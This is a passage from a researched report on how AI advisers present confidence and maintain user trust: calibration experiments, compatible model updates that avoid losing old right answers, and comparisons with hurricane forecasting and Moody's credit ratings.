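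Trust in GPT-5 also started high. In the fourth experiment, before it had any track record, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. A good record made GPT-5 much more persuasive than a mixed one, but made little difference for human advisers (51% with a good record, 45% with a mixed one).

None of these experiments varied how steady the advice was. The assistants also had instructions to persuade, which a supply adviser would not have, and the first three experiments used only students. Still, the experiments show how much people need some sign that an adviser is unreliable when outcomes come late or never. Changes in the adviser's answers can be one such sign, so smoothing them out would do less harm if the display showed the uncertainty another way.

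### Learning what a stated confidence means

With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for a misleading figure. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI guessed which colour had the most dots and stated its confidence. Participants judged whether the guess was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do better than chance only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

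The AI was right half the time in every condition, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| AI's stated confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people did as well when the AI's confidence was too high or too low as when it was standard. When it was too high, they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong guesses at first but only 19% by the end. The reversed pattern was much harder. With it, 44% of participants were still right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

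Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple formula. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that a person infers from it, then

log-odds of *v* = *b* + *w* × log-odds of *c*.

The number *b* is the person's baseline trust, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. After each trial, people adjust both numbers according to how wrong they were. At the start, participants treated a stated confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance that the AI was right. The fitted values imply that by the end they treated it as about a 13% chance when the AI was overconfident and about a 92% chance when it was underconfident.

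This is encouraging for a display with a fixed bias, but less so for smoothing. With the halfway smoothing described earlier, a display of 48% means an estimate of 60% if yesterday's display was 36%, but an estimate of 36% if it was 60%. The manager therefore can't learn a single meaning for 48%. A manager who didn't know the smoothing rule would have to work it out, and the experiment gives no indication of how quickly people would do that.

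The manager would also learn more slowly than the participants in the experiment, who saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. If the supplier delivers once a fortnight, the manager would need almost two years to see that many. Unlike the participants, though, the manager could check the AI's guess by calling the supplier.

### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

There is a serious case for distorting an adviser's figures. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people made better decisions when advice looked more confident than it should have. If people ignore a correct 70% but would act on 80%, showing them 80% might serve them better.

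Participants worked on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing people's income levels from census data. They answered each question, saw advice with a stated confidence, and could then revise their answer. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, which stood in for an AI model. It was right 78–90% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 64–73% for people working alone.

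People left their answer unchanged about half the time, even though the advice was usually better than their own judgement. Vodrahalli and colleagues used data from these interactions to predict how people would respond to different levels of confidence, then searched for the distortion that should most improve their final answers. The distortion multiplies the log-odds of the adviser's probability by *α*, then moves the result a further *β* away from zero. The advice still favours the same answer, but even hesitant advice looks fairly confident.

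In the main experiment, 50 Americans did each task, and the researchers randomly showed them either the AI's original confidence or an exaggerated version. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports that exaggeration improved accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. With another 50 people per task in the United Kingdom, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. These are useful gains from changing only the displayed confidence, but the groups were small and the size of the effect is uncertain.

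The experiment supports judging a display by the decisions people make with it, which is also the standard behind the argument for smoothing. It doesn't support making the display steadier. Exaggeration moves figures away from 50%, so when an estimate crosses 50%, the displayed figure jumps much further than the estimate does. The next table applies a simple version of this exaggeration (*α* = 1 and *β* = 1) to the supplier adviser's five estimates from the earlier smoothing example.

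| Day | Current estimate | Smoothed display | Exaggerated display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 45% | 37.5% | 23% |
| 3 | 35% | 36.3% | 17% |
| 4 | 60% | 48.1% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 61.6% | 89% |

The estimate's daily changes add up to 65 points, compared with 34 for the smoothed display and about 89 for the exaggerated one. On day 4, the exaggerated display makes the need for a backup obvious, while the smoothed one hides it. But the exaggerated display would also show a change from 49% to 51% as a jump from 26% to 74%, which would make the change look important even if it were only noise.

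The benefit therefore seems to come from a clearer signal. Stanford HAI reports that people changed their answers far more often when the stated confidence was 80–90% than when it was 60–70%. A designer could make the signal clearer without distorting the probability by adding a recommendation, such as "60% chance of a missed delivery. Order a backup." The experiment didn't compare exaggeration with this more honest alternative.

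Exaggeration also helps only if people would otherwise rely too little on good advice. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggeration raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points when the advice was right 85% of the time, but by only 0.7 points when it was right 75%. If the adviser were less accurate than its users, exaggeration could make their decisions worse. People who discuss a question with a chatbot often rely on it too much already, as the experiments with consistently wrong assistants found.

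The benefit might not last once people saw the results of their decisions. Participants in the Stanford experiment never learned whether individual answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the AI's confidence was too high. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people who got immediate feedback learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials. A user who learns to read 80% as 70% no longer benefits from the exaggeration. They wouldn't necessarily be worse off than before, because a fixed exaggeration can be reversed, but the designer might be tempted to exaggerate more.

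Someone who found out that a company had deliberately altered the figures might react more strongly and reject all of its advice, but neither experiment tested this. The exaggeration would probably last longest where feedback is slow, but users there are also least able to notice when it misleads them. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people and say it is currently unsuitable for practical use.

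### Adjusting the help instead of the number

An adviser can also respond to a user's trust without changing its stated confidence. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with members of the public who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms. Each condition had 30 participants for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. Each participant made 30 decisions with advice from a simulated AI and learned the right answer after every one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

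Trust strongly predicted how people responded when the AI next disagreed with them. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These comparisons combine decisions from different doctors, so they may partly reflect differences between trusting and sceptical doctors rather than changes in each doctor's trust.

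The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to different kinds of help. In one condition, when trust fell below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. In low-trust cases where the person and the AI had disagreed, this reduced rejections of correct advice by 13–31% and improved final decisions by 10–19%, depending on the task. In another condition, when trust rose above 8, the AI gave reasons it might be wrong. This reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23% and improved decisions by 8–20% in the high-trust cases.

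Explanations were less useful when the AI gave them every time. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always got explanations saw many misleading ones and so trusted explanations less. A ten-second pause before people could accept advice also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. But a message that the AI was "thinking", when it was doing no extra thinking, did not help people whose trust was low.

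These results weaken the argument for smoothing advice to protect trust. If a manager loses faith in good advice because it changed, the adviser can show the new estimate and explain the evidence for it. If the manager trusts a steady figure too much, the adviser can explain what might make it wrong. However, the experiments didn't test trust lost because advice changed, and explanations may work differently in that case.

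An AI adviser that adapts to the user's trust also needs an estimate of that trust. The participants reported their trust after every decision, which a busy manager is unlikely to do for long. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's recent interactions with the AI, but couldn't predict moments of high or low trust accurately enough. If the estimate were wrong, the AI could give more reasons for doubt to someone already ignoring good advice.

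## Changes between versions of a model

A user's trust in an adviser comes from experience with a particular version of it. Over several months, the purchasing manager learns which recommendations to check and which to accept. When the developer replaces the model, some of what the manager learned no longer applies, even if the new model is more accurate. People may be slow to notice, because they carry expectations forward. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how a user who has seen an AI do well may expect more of it on the next task, even when that task is quite different.

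### How a better adviser can make a worse team

Suppose the manager now uses the adviser for 100 deliveries from many suppliers, 75 by road and 25 by sea. The old version gives the right recommendation for 80. All 20 errors are on sea deliveries, because it misjudges port delays. The manager has noticed this and therefore phones the supplier about every sea delivery, but accepts the recommendation for every road delivery. If the calls catch every error, the manager makes 100 good decisions.

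The developer then releases a version that is right 85 times. It is much more accurate about ports but makes 10 errors on road deliveries, which the manager no longer checks.

| Version | Right on its own | Errors by sea (checked) | Errors by road (accepted) | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| New, with errors in new places | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| New, compatible | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100 |

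The adviser has improved by five points, but the manager's decisions have become ten points worse. The last row shows a compatible update, which is right wherever the old version was right. It doesn't improve the manager's decisions at first, because the manager's calls were already catching the errors it removes. The benefit comes later, when the manager notices that fewer sea deliveries need a call.

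The harm depends on the manager having learned where the old version failed. A manager who accepted every recommendation would have gone from 80 good decisions to 85.

### Measuring and training for compatibility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues introduced the idea of a compatible update in two 2019 papers, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and the shorter *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They borrowed the term from software engineering, where a backward-compatible update still works with older programs. In their example, a doctor has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on those patients, and the doctor doesn't know this.

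Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the supplier example, the old version was right 80 times. If the new version gets only the 10 road deliveries wrong among those 80, its score is 70/80, or 87.5%.

The score counts all lost answers equally, although some matter more than others. The old version was right about five of the sea deliveries, and losing those answers would do no harm because the manager checks those deliveries anyway. Bansal and colleagues also define a local kind of compatibility, which counts only the right answers that a particular user trusts. But a developer with many users can't easily track what each one trusts, so the score covers every right answer.

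To produce compatible updates, they changed the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The new loss is

*L* + *λD*,

where *L* is the ordinary loss and *D* is the same loss counted only on examples that the old version got right. This amounts to giving those examples a weight of 1 + *λ*. With *λ* = 1, a mistake on one of them counts twice as much as a mistake on an example the old version got wrong.

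Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how updates to an AI affect the people it advises. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the answer computed for them, which was always right but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on objects that were both blue and square.

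After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers earned more when the update introduced no new errors. When the updated Marvin made errors in cases it had previously got right, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had never improved. Their performance dropped after the update, then stabilised as they learned the new pattern of errors.

The game was designed to let workers learn when Marvin was wrong: its errors followed a simple rule, and workers saw the result of every decision immediately. People who use a language model may never learn so clearly where it fails, in which case an update would hurt them less.

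Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates on three real datasets, predicting whether offenders would reoffend, borrowers would default and hospital patients would die. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. The new model was always more accurate overall. With logistic regression, the compatibility scores were 72% for reoffending, 66% for default and 40% for hospital deaths. With a small neural network, they were 53%, 63% and 76%. Some of the old model's right answers were probably due to luck because it had so few training examples, so a typical commercial update may score higher.

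They then retrained the logistic regression with different values of *λ* to measure how much predictive performance fell as compatibility rose. On all three datasets, the first half of the possible gain in compatibility generally reduced performance only a little, and further gains reduced it noticeably more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities gave worse results, because the new model also learned from the old one's poor estimates.

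The best tradeoff may depend on the user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted updates to different groups of users. One version of its method improved the tradeoff by 72% for one group but made it 21% worse for another.

### Right answers that language models lose

Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in five updates to small open-weight models. Their flip rate is the share of questions the old model answered correctly that the new one gets wrong, so it equals 100% minus the compatibility score. The table gives their results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

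| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro flips | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, each updated model got wrong roughly 25–29% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly, whether overall accuracy rose by 14 points or fell slightly. These rates are high partly because the test is hard for small models. The newer Qwen model was right on only about 44% of the questions, so if its right answers had been independent of its predecessor's, it would have lost about 56% of the old right answers. Very accurate models can't lose as many, because a model that is wrong on 3% of all questions can have lost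 right answers on at most 3% of them.

Some flips between versions are only noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with the newer model reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. Cacioli then shuffled the version labels at random to estimate the losses that chance alone would produce. The Llama losses were larger than that estimate, but the Qwen losses were not.

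Asking each question only once measured the change poorly. For the Llama pair, a quarter of the differences in a single run were noise, and a single run missed 42% of the reliable changes. Some of the reliable changes may also be due to chance in training, which can make two equally accurate models disagree.

Cacioli also found that the losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, where about three questions deteriorated for every two that improved. Qwen 3 got worse at law. This concentration matters because users can learn which subjects a model is reliable in. A physics teacher who trusted Llama 3 would have had reason to check its successor more often, even though the overall score had risen. If the losses were scattered at random, users could not have known which answers to trust before the update, so the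 update would do little harm beyond its effect on average accuracy.

### Reducing the flips

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted compatible training to language models. Developers often fit a general model to one task by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and they have to train a new one when the general model changes. The researchers trained this new adapter further, pulling it towards the old model's probabilities wherever it predicted the wrong next token and towards the new model's wherever it was right.

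The next table compares ordinary updates with compatible ones. Here the flip rate is a share of all questions, so it is lower than it would be under Sheng and Lu's definition. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Update and test | Flips, ordinary → compatible | Accuracy, ordinary → compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
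| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 5.9% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 50.7% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 2.0% → 2.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

In the Llama update, compatible training made the model more accurate, which by itself would reduce flips. But flips fell by 41% and total errors by only 24%, so the method did more than raise accuracy. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the new adapter combined the two models' knowledge. The clearest loss of accuracy was in the update from Phi 1, which solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems and so had almost nothing worth preserving.

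Other methods limit the losses directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this while training a model to decline questions it can't answer. The researchers use a separate set of images to measure how many right answers the model loses by declining, and adjust how readily it declines accordingly. A developer could set a similar limit for an ordinary update, for instance by rejecting any new version that loses more than 2% of the previous version's right answers.

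Protecting a model's old knowledge can make it harder to add new knowledge. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that learn new categories. Its method protects the old categories by preserving the gap between the right category's score and the scores of its rivals, but the paper warns that this can make the model worse at the new categories. An adviser trained this way might stay reliable on familiar suppliers but be slow to learn about new ones.

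A developer can also keep both versions and send the riskiest questions to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of questions in three cases. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one, didn't change in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. The gain amounts to about three problems on a programming test with at most 164. They had also chosen the signal for flagging risky questions after seeing the results.

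Flipped answers are hard to identify. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence was lower for a flipped answer than for a preserved one 82–85% of the time. But a developer usually doesn't know which answers were correct. Across all questions, the figure was only 59–63%, where guessing would give 50%.

### The case against compatibility

Compatible training can preserve mistakes and biases that ought to change. The loss that Bansal and colleagues recommend protects only right answers, but Echterhoff and colleagues argue that if a new model can't answer a question correctly, it should at least make the same mistake as before, because users may have found ways to cope with it. That makes sense if users always catch the mistake, but it is a bad idea if some have never noticed it, since a different wrong answer might have alerted them. Echterhoff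 and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could pass on the old model's biases, which they did not test.

Users' habits can also be out of date. If ports become more reliable and the adviser learns to predict them, a manager who still phones about every sea delivery is wasting time. That habit is still safe after a compatible update, so the manager has little reason to question it.

It is also unclear which old answers to protect when an adviser gives probabilities. If the old version put the chance of a missed delivery at 51% and the new one puts it at 49%, the recommendation changes from ordering a backup to waiting. If the supplier then misses the delivery, the score counts the change as a lost right answer, although the two estimates were about equally good. Training on many such cases would preserve some answers that the old version got right by luck. In other fields, there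 may be no agreed answer. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally accepted definition or test.

Still, giving up some accuracy for compatibility can be worthwhile, as a rough comparison using the payoffs from Bansal and colleagues' game shows. In the supplier example, each right recommendation that the manager accepts would earn 4 cents, each wrong one would lose 16, and deliveries the manager checks would earn nothing. A compatible version is right 85 times out of 100. An incompatible one is right 90 times, but all 10 of its errors are on road deliveries.

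While the manager keeps the old habits, the compatible version earns $3.00 per 100 deliveries and the incompatible one earns $1.00. Once the manager knows exactly where each version fails, the compatible version earns $3.40 and the incompatible one $3.60. The incompatible version thus earns $2.00 less per 100 deliveries before the manager adjusts and only $0.20 more afterwards. If adjusting takes 40 deliveries, the incompatible version needs another 400 to catch up, and the developer may have replaced it by then.

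That result assumes that a wrong decision loses four times what a right one earns, and that the manager learned the old pattern perfectly. With milder penalties or a less attentive manager, the more accurate version would catch up sooner. A developer who gave up five points of accuracy at every update would also fall further behind each time. The evidence supports making a new version compatible with the old one where this sacrifices almost no accuracy, and being much more reluctant where it sacrifices more.

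### Telling users what changed

Users could change their habits at once if they knew where the new version failed, but they often don't know that anything has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) notes that design guidelines encourage developers to announce changes in what a model can do, but that testing every specialised use thoroughly can be impractical, so updates are often silent or barely explained.

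Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when even experts can't tell why a new version answers the same question differently. He considers "update cards", short notices that list changes in a model's performance, training data and known limits. These would be hard to maintain for a model that changes every other day, and a general notice may not help with a particular decision. A notice that reads "better on ports, worse on roads" would help the manager, but "improved accuracy on logistics tasks" would encourage the wrong response.

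Examples can work better than a general notice. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, most participants watched the old and updated agents side by side and chose which to keep. Some watched them on the grid where they had made their corrections, and others on a grid where the agents' scores differed most.

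When the update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the original grid kept the better agent only 42.0% of the time, although the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. People who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking users whether an explanation helped would not have revealed which grid led to better choices.

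The manager could make a similar comparison by running both versions on last year's deliveries and checking where they disagree. However, the new model's training data may include reports of last year's events, which would make it look better than it is. Comparing the versions on future deliveries would be a fairer test.

Retraining users takes more effort. Bansal and colleagues point out that frequent updates would require frequent retraining, that an update can change more than people can relearn, and that someone has to work out what to teach. They see retraining as a supplement to compatibility, not a replacement. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) recommends explaining the change when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

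Explaining individual answers does not make up for changes between versions. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) found that when an update changed an AI's explanations, people followed its recommendations as often as before, although their trust and satisfaction could change.

### Staying on the old version

Users can avoid the disruption for a time if the developer offers version pinning, which lets them keep using a fixed version of the model. Pinning protects them from sudden drops in performance. For example, Cacioli cites earlier research in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

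But an unchanged model can become less accurate as the world changes. In Hatherley's example, a hospital replaces its records software, and a diagnostic system may then misread the new data. Even if it reads the latest news, the supplier adviser could misjudge a shipping route that opened after its training. It would also keep making its 20 errors on sea deliveries. Developers eventually retire old versions, so pinning usually postpones the change.

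The delay is most useful if the manager runs both versions during it. The versions disagree whenever the new one gets wrong an answer that the old one got right, so the manager can find new errors by checking the disagreements. In the supplier example, the manager already telephones about every sea delivery. On road deliveries, the versions disagree 10 times, and each time the new one is wrong. With ten extra calls, the manager would catch every new error and get back to 100 good decisions.

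With real models there would be more disagreements, some of them noise. Asking each version the same question several times would remove many of the noisy ones. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question are enough for a fairly reliable comparison. The manager would pay for the extra queries and calls only until the new pattern of errors became clear, and could then switch to the more accurate version.

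## What happened with hurricane forecasts and credit ratings

AI advisers are too new to have a long record of deliberate smoothing, but hurricane forecasters and credit rating agencies have held back revisions for decades, for much the same reasons an AI designer might. Researchers have compared the accuracy of both with that of less steady rivals.

### How hurricane forecasters change a forecast

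The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each tropical storm every six hours, predicting the position of its centre up to five days ahead. The computer models that forecasters use can move a storm's predicted path a long way from one run to the next. Berg and Brown (2011), two of the Center's specialists, explain in *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* that the previous official forecast strongly constrains the next one, so changes are normally small. Their heading for this rule is "Don't Make Any Sudden Moves!", with the exception "unless you really, really have to".

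Hurricane forecasters try to avoid moving a storm's predicted path one way and then back. They call this windshield-wipering and believe it damages their credibility. Trust did fall in most of the snow-forecast experiments when forecasts changed, but usually only slightly.

Berg and Brown use Hurricane Dennis, in July 2005, to illustrate the rule. The official forecast and the average of the models both pointed to the western end of the Florida panhandle. Six hours later the models shifted west towards New Orleans, but the forecasters moved their predicted path only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours after that, most of the models had shifted back, leaving the official forecast near the middle of them and very close to the path Dennis took.

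During Hurricane Irene in August 2011, the rule first made the forecasters slow to adjust and then helped them. On 21 and 22 August they moved the forecast path east in three consecutive advisories, and after two of those moves it was still west of the models' average. Under Nordhaus's test, a run of revisions in one direction is a sign of slow adjustment. On 24 August the models' predicted paths shifted farther out to sea, then moved back towards the official forecast within 12 hours. The forecasters avoided two needless changes by not following them.

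The Center still works this way. In their training slides, *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*, Zelinsky and Pasch (2023) teach that "it is better to lag events a little bit" than to go back and forth. They say forecasters usually wait several hours before declaring that a storm has changed course.

### What the small steps cost

Brennan (2017), also at the Center, wrote in *Tropical Cyclone Track Overview, Challenges, and Forecast Philosophy* that averages of several models often beat the official track forecast. Brennan thought the lag caused by this rule might be one reason.

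More recent figures suggest that keeping forecasts consistent sacrifices little accuracy, if any. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared the track errors of four- and five-day forecasts with how much each forecast changed from one cycle to the next. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts were more consistent than all five models and model averages in the comparison. They were also more accurate than four of them and about as accurate as the fifth, an average of leading models. In the eastern Pacific, a similar average was as accurate as the official forecasts or slightly more so, but less consistent.

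The table gives average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles, including those of a new AI model from Google DeepMind.

| Ocean and lead time | Official forecast | Average of leading models | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2 days | 49.2 | 60.1 | 41.4 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 98.8 | 66.5 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 189.7 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2 days | 41.1 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
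| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 64.7 | 45.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 128.3 | 87.3 |

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rule. Forecasters know things that a simple average leaves out, such as which models have handled the current storm badly. That knowledge may have made up for accuracy they lost by changing their forecasts slowly. It seems to have helped with Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, when the models disagreed widely. According to NOAA, the Center's parent agency, the official forecast of Melissa's path was more accurate than nearly all the models.

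With the DeepMind model available, forecasters may lose more accuracy by following the rule. The model's three-day error was 18% lower than the official one in the Atlantic and 14% lower in the eastern Pacific. Forecasters lose little by staying close to their previous forecast when every model is noisy, but they lose more when one model is clearly better and they don't fully follow it. One season is a small sample, though, and 2025 was the first in which the Center used AI models in its live forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports, however, that the model's wind speed forecasts had only matched the official ones by early September 2026.

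Users also can't judge a forecast's reliability by its steadiness. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in ensemble forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks*, studied forecasts from three weather centres, each of which runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Across 139 cases from 2019 to 2021, they found no link between how much successive forecasts jumped and how accurate they were. The jumpiest cases also differed from centre to centre, which suggests that many jumps came from the models rather than the storms. They advise users to judge how confident to be in a forecast by how far apart a model's runs are, and to combine models from several centres to reduce the jumps.

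They also calculated that when a new forecast arrives 12 hours after a five-day forecast, the predicted position typically moves 80–90 km to one side. Forecasters could publish that figure so that people expect such changes, without holding back any revision.

### The windstorm that missed Seattle

In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State were slow to downgrade a warning. Early in the week, models predicted that the remains of Typhoon Songda would reach the Pacific Northwest on Saturday as a storm as deep as the region's notorious Columbus Day Storm of 1962. On Thursday, nearly all the models switched to predicting a much weaker and smaller storm.

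A high wind warning for Puget Sound was still in effect on Saturday, with gusts of up to 65 mph expected, according to Westside Seattle's *Second powerful wind storm brought high winds but few problems*. The meteorologist Cliff Mass (2016) writes in *A Deeper Look at Saturday's Storm* that the actual gusts over Seattle were mostly 30–40 mph. The storm caused damage elsewhere, and Associated Press (2016) reported that thousands of people in the region were still without power on Sunday.

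The forecasters had taken the new evidence into account. On Thursday morning the National Weather Service's Seattle office published a one-in-three chance of a historic windstorm and a two-in-three chance that the storm would pass farther offshore, bringing Puget Sound the kind of wind it normally gets a couple of times a season. Mass calls this a masterful job but thinks that he and other meteorologists failed to get the message across. Some news outlets kept promoting a repeat of 1962, shoppers emptied the shelves, and organisations cancelled activities at times when there was no threat.

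The case for a downgrade was also less clear than it looks in hindsight. CW3E (2016), a weather research centre in San Diego, found that the main American model had moved the storm's predicted path closer to shore as Saturday approached. The storm was so compact that it spared Seattle by passing about 60 miles from its predicted path, which Mass considers a modest error for a forecast made a day ahead.

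Keeping the warning wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a one-in-three chance of a historic storm may well justify telling people to prepare. The problem was that many people heard the same alarm on Friday as on Wednesday, although the probability of such a storm had fallen. Forecasters could have kept the recommendation and made the lower probability much more prominent. If they kept the warning to protect their credibility, it didn't work. HeraldNet, a local news site, quoted the Seattle office admitting that its forecast had been wrong and hoping that people would not ignore future warnings.

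### Why credit ratings change slowly

A credit rating grades how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. Moody's, one of the two dominant agencies, uses 21 grades from Aaa down to C, and each step is called a notch. The top ten grades are investment grade and the rest are speculative.

Rating agencies try to respond only to lasting changes in risk, an approach they call rating through the cycle. *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (Kiff and Kisser, 2018) says the agencies try to predict which borrowers would deteriorate badly under moderate stress. If a company's sales dip in a recession but analysts expect it to recover, its rating should stay the same. A rating based only on the company's current condition would fall and then rise again.

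Contracts and regulations make changes in ratings expensive. Many investors forbid their fund managers to hold speculative bonds. When Moody's downgrades a company from Baa3, the lowest investment grade, to Ba1, some of those managers have to sell. Loan agreements may also require the company to pay more interest or put up collateral after a downgrade. If Moody's reversed the downgrade a month later, the funds would pay trading costs twice, once to sell the bonds and once to buy them back, and the company might already have cut jobs or investment.

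In *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (2006), Cantor and Mann give these costs as the reason users want steady ratings. They were writing for Moody's, which had consulted its users four years earlier about making ratings more timely. After more than 35 meetings with investors, companies, regulators and others, Moody's concluded that they preferred stability and left its practices largely unchanged.

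Agencies also keep ratings steady by ranking borrowers by risk instead of promising a fixed probability of default, so a recession that makes every borrower riskier can leave the ranking unchanged. *Sovereign credit ratings*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, explains that this avoids a tradeoff between accuracy and stability. It works only for users who need a ranking. The purchasing manager could use one to choose between suppliers, but it wouldn't show whether this week's risk is high enough to justify ordering a backup.

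### Moody's study of its own ratings

Cantor and Mann measured how much accuracy Moody's gave up for stability. They compared its ratings with ratings calculated by formula from companies' share prices and debts. The data covered 2,820 companies and 299 defaults between 1999 and 2005. The market-based ratings changed 18 times for every change by Moody's.

They measured accuracy by how well the ratings ranked companies that defaulted within a year below those that didn't. This accuracy ratio is 100% for a perfect ranking and about zero for a random one. They measured stability by the share of ratings that stayed the same for a year.

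| Ratings | Accuracy ratio | Unchanged after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based | 84.6% | 13.7% |
| Moody's | just over 80% | just over 78% |

Moody's accuracy ratio of 80% means that in pairs of one company that defaulted and one that didn't, the defaulter had the worse rating 90% of the time, counting ties as half. The market-based ratings had a ratio of 84.6%, which corresponds to 92%. Moody's therefore ranked about two fewer pairs in every hundred correctly, but only about 22% of its ratings changed in a year, compared with 86% of the market-based ones.

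Cantor and Mann then smoothed the market-based ratings in several ways and plotted the accuracy and stability of each version. One filter changed the displayed rating only when the market-based rating was at least a set number of notches away, and then moved it the whole distance at once. Another changed it only after a gap had lasted a set number of months, and others combined the two tests. The filter based only on the size of the gap was more stable than the others at any given level of accuracy, so tracking how long a gap had lasted brought no benefit.

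A likely explanation is that share prices already reflect most public news, so waiting for confirmation adds delay but little information. Waiting might be more informative with an AI adviser, because its estimate can jump due to random sampling or one misleading article, and a jump that persists the next day is more likely to be real.

The filter matched the stability of Moody's ratings only when it ignored every gap smaller than five notches, and it was then slightly less accurate than Moody's. Moody's analysts therefore did a little better than a simple mechanical rule, though Cantor and Mann acknowledge that a more sophisticated rule might have done better still.

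Moody's also publishes signals that change more readily than the rating. An outlook shows which way a rating may move, and a watchlist shows that the agency is reviewing a rating for a possible change. In data from 1996 to 2003, companies under review for a downgrade defaulted about as often as companies rated two notches lower with a stable outlook. A negative outlook was equivalent to one notch. Adjusting the ratings for these signals made them more accurate and somewhat less stable, with about the same combination of accuracy and stability as a four-notch filter. Investors bound by rating rules can use the steadier rating, while those who want more current information can follow the outlook.

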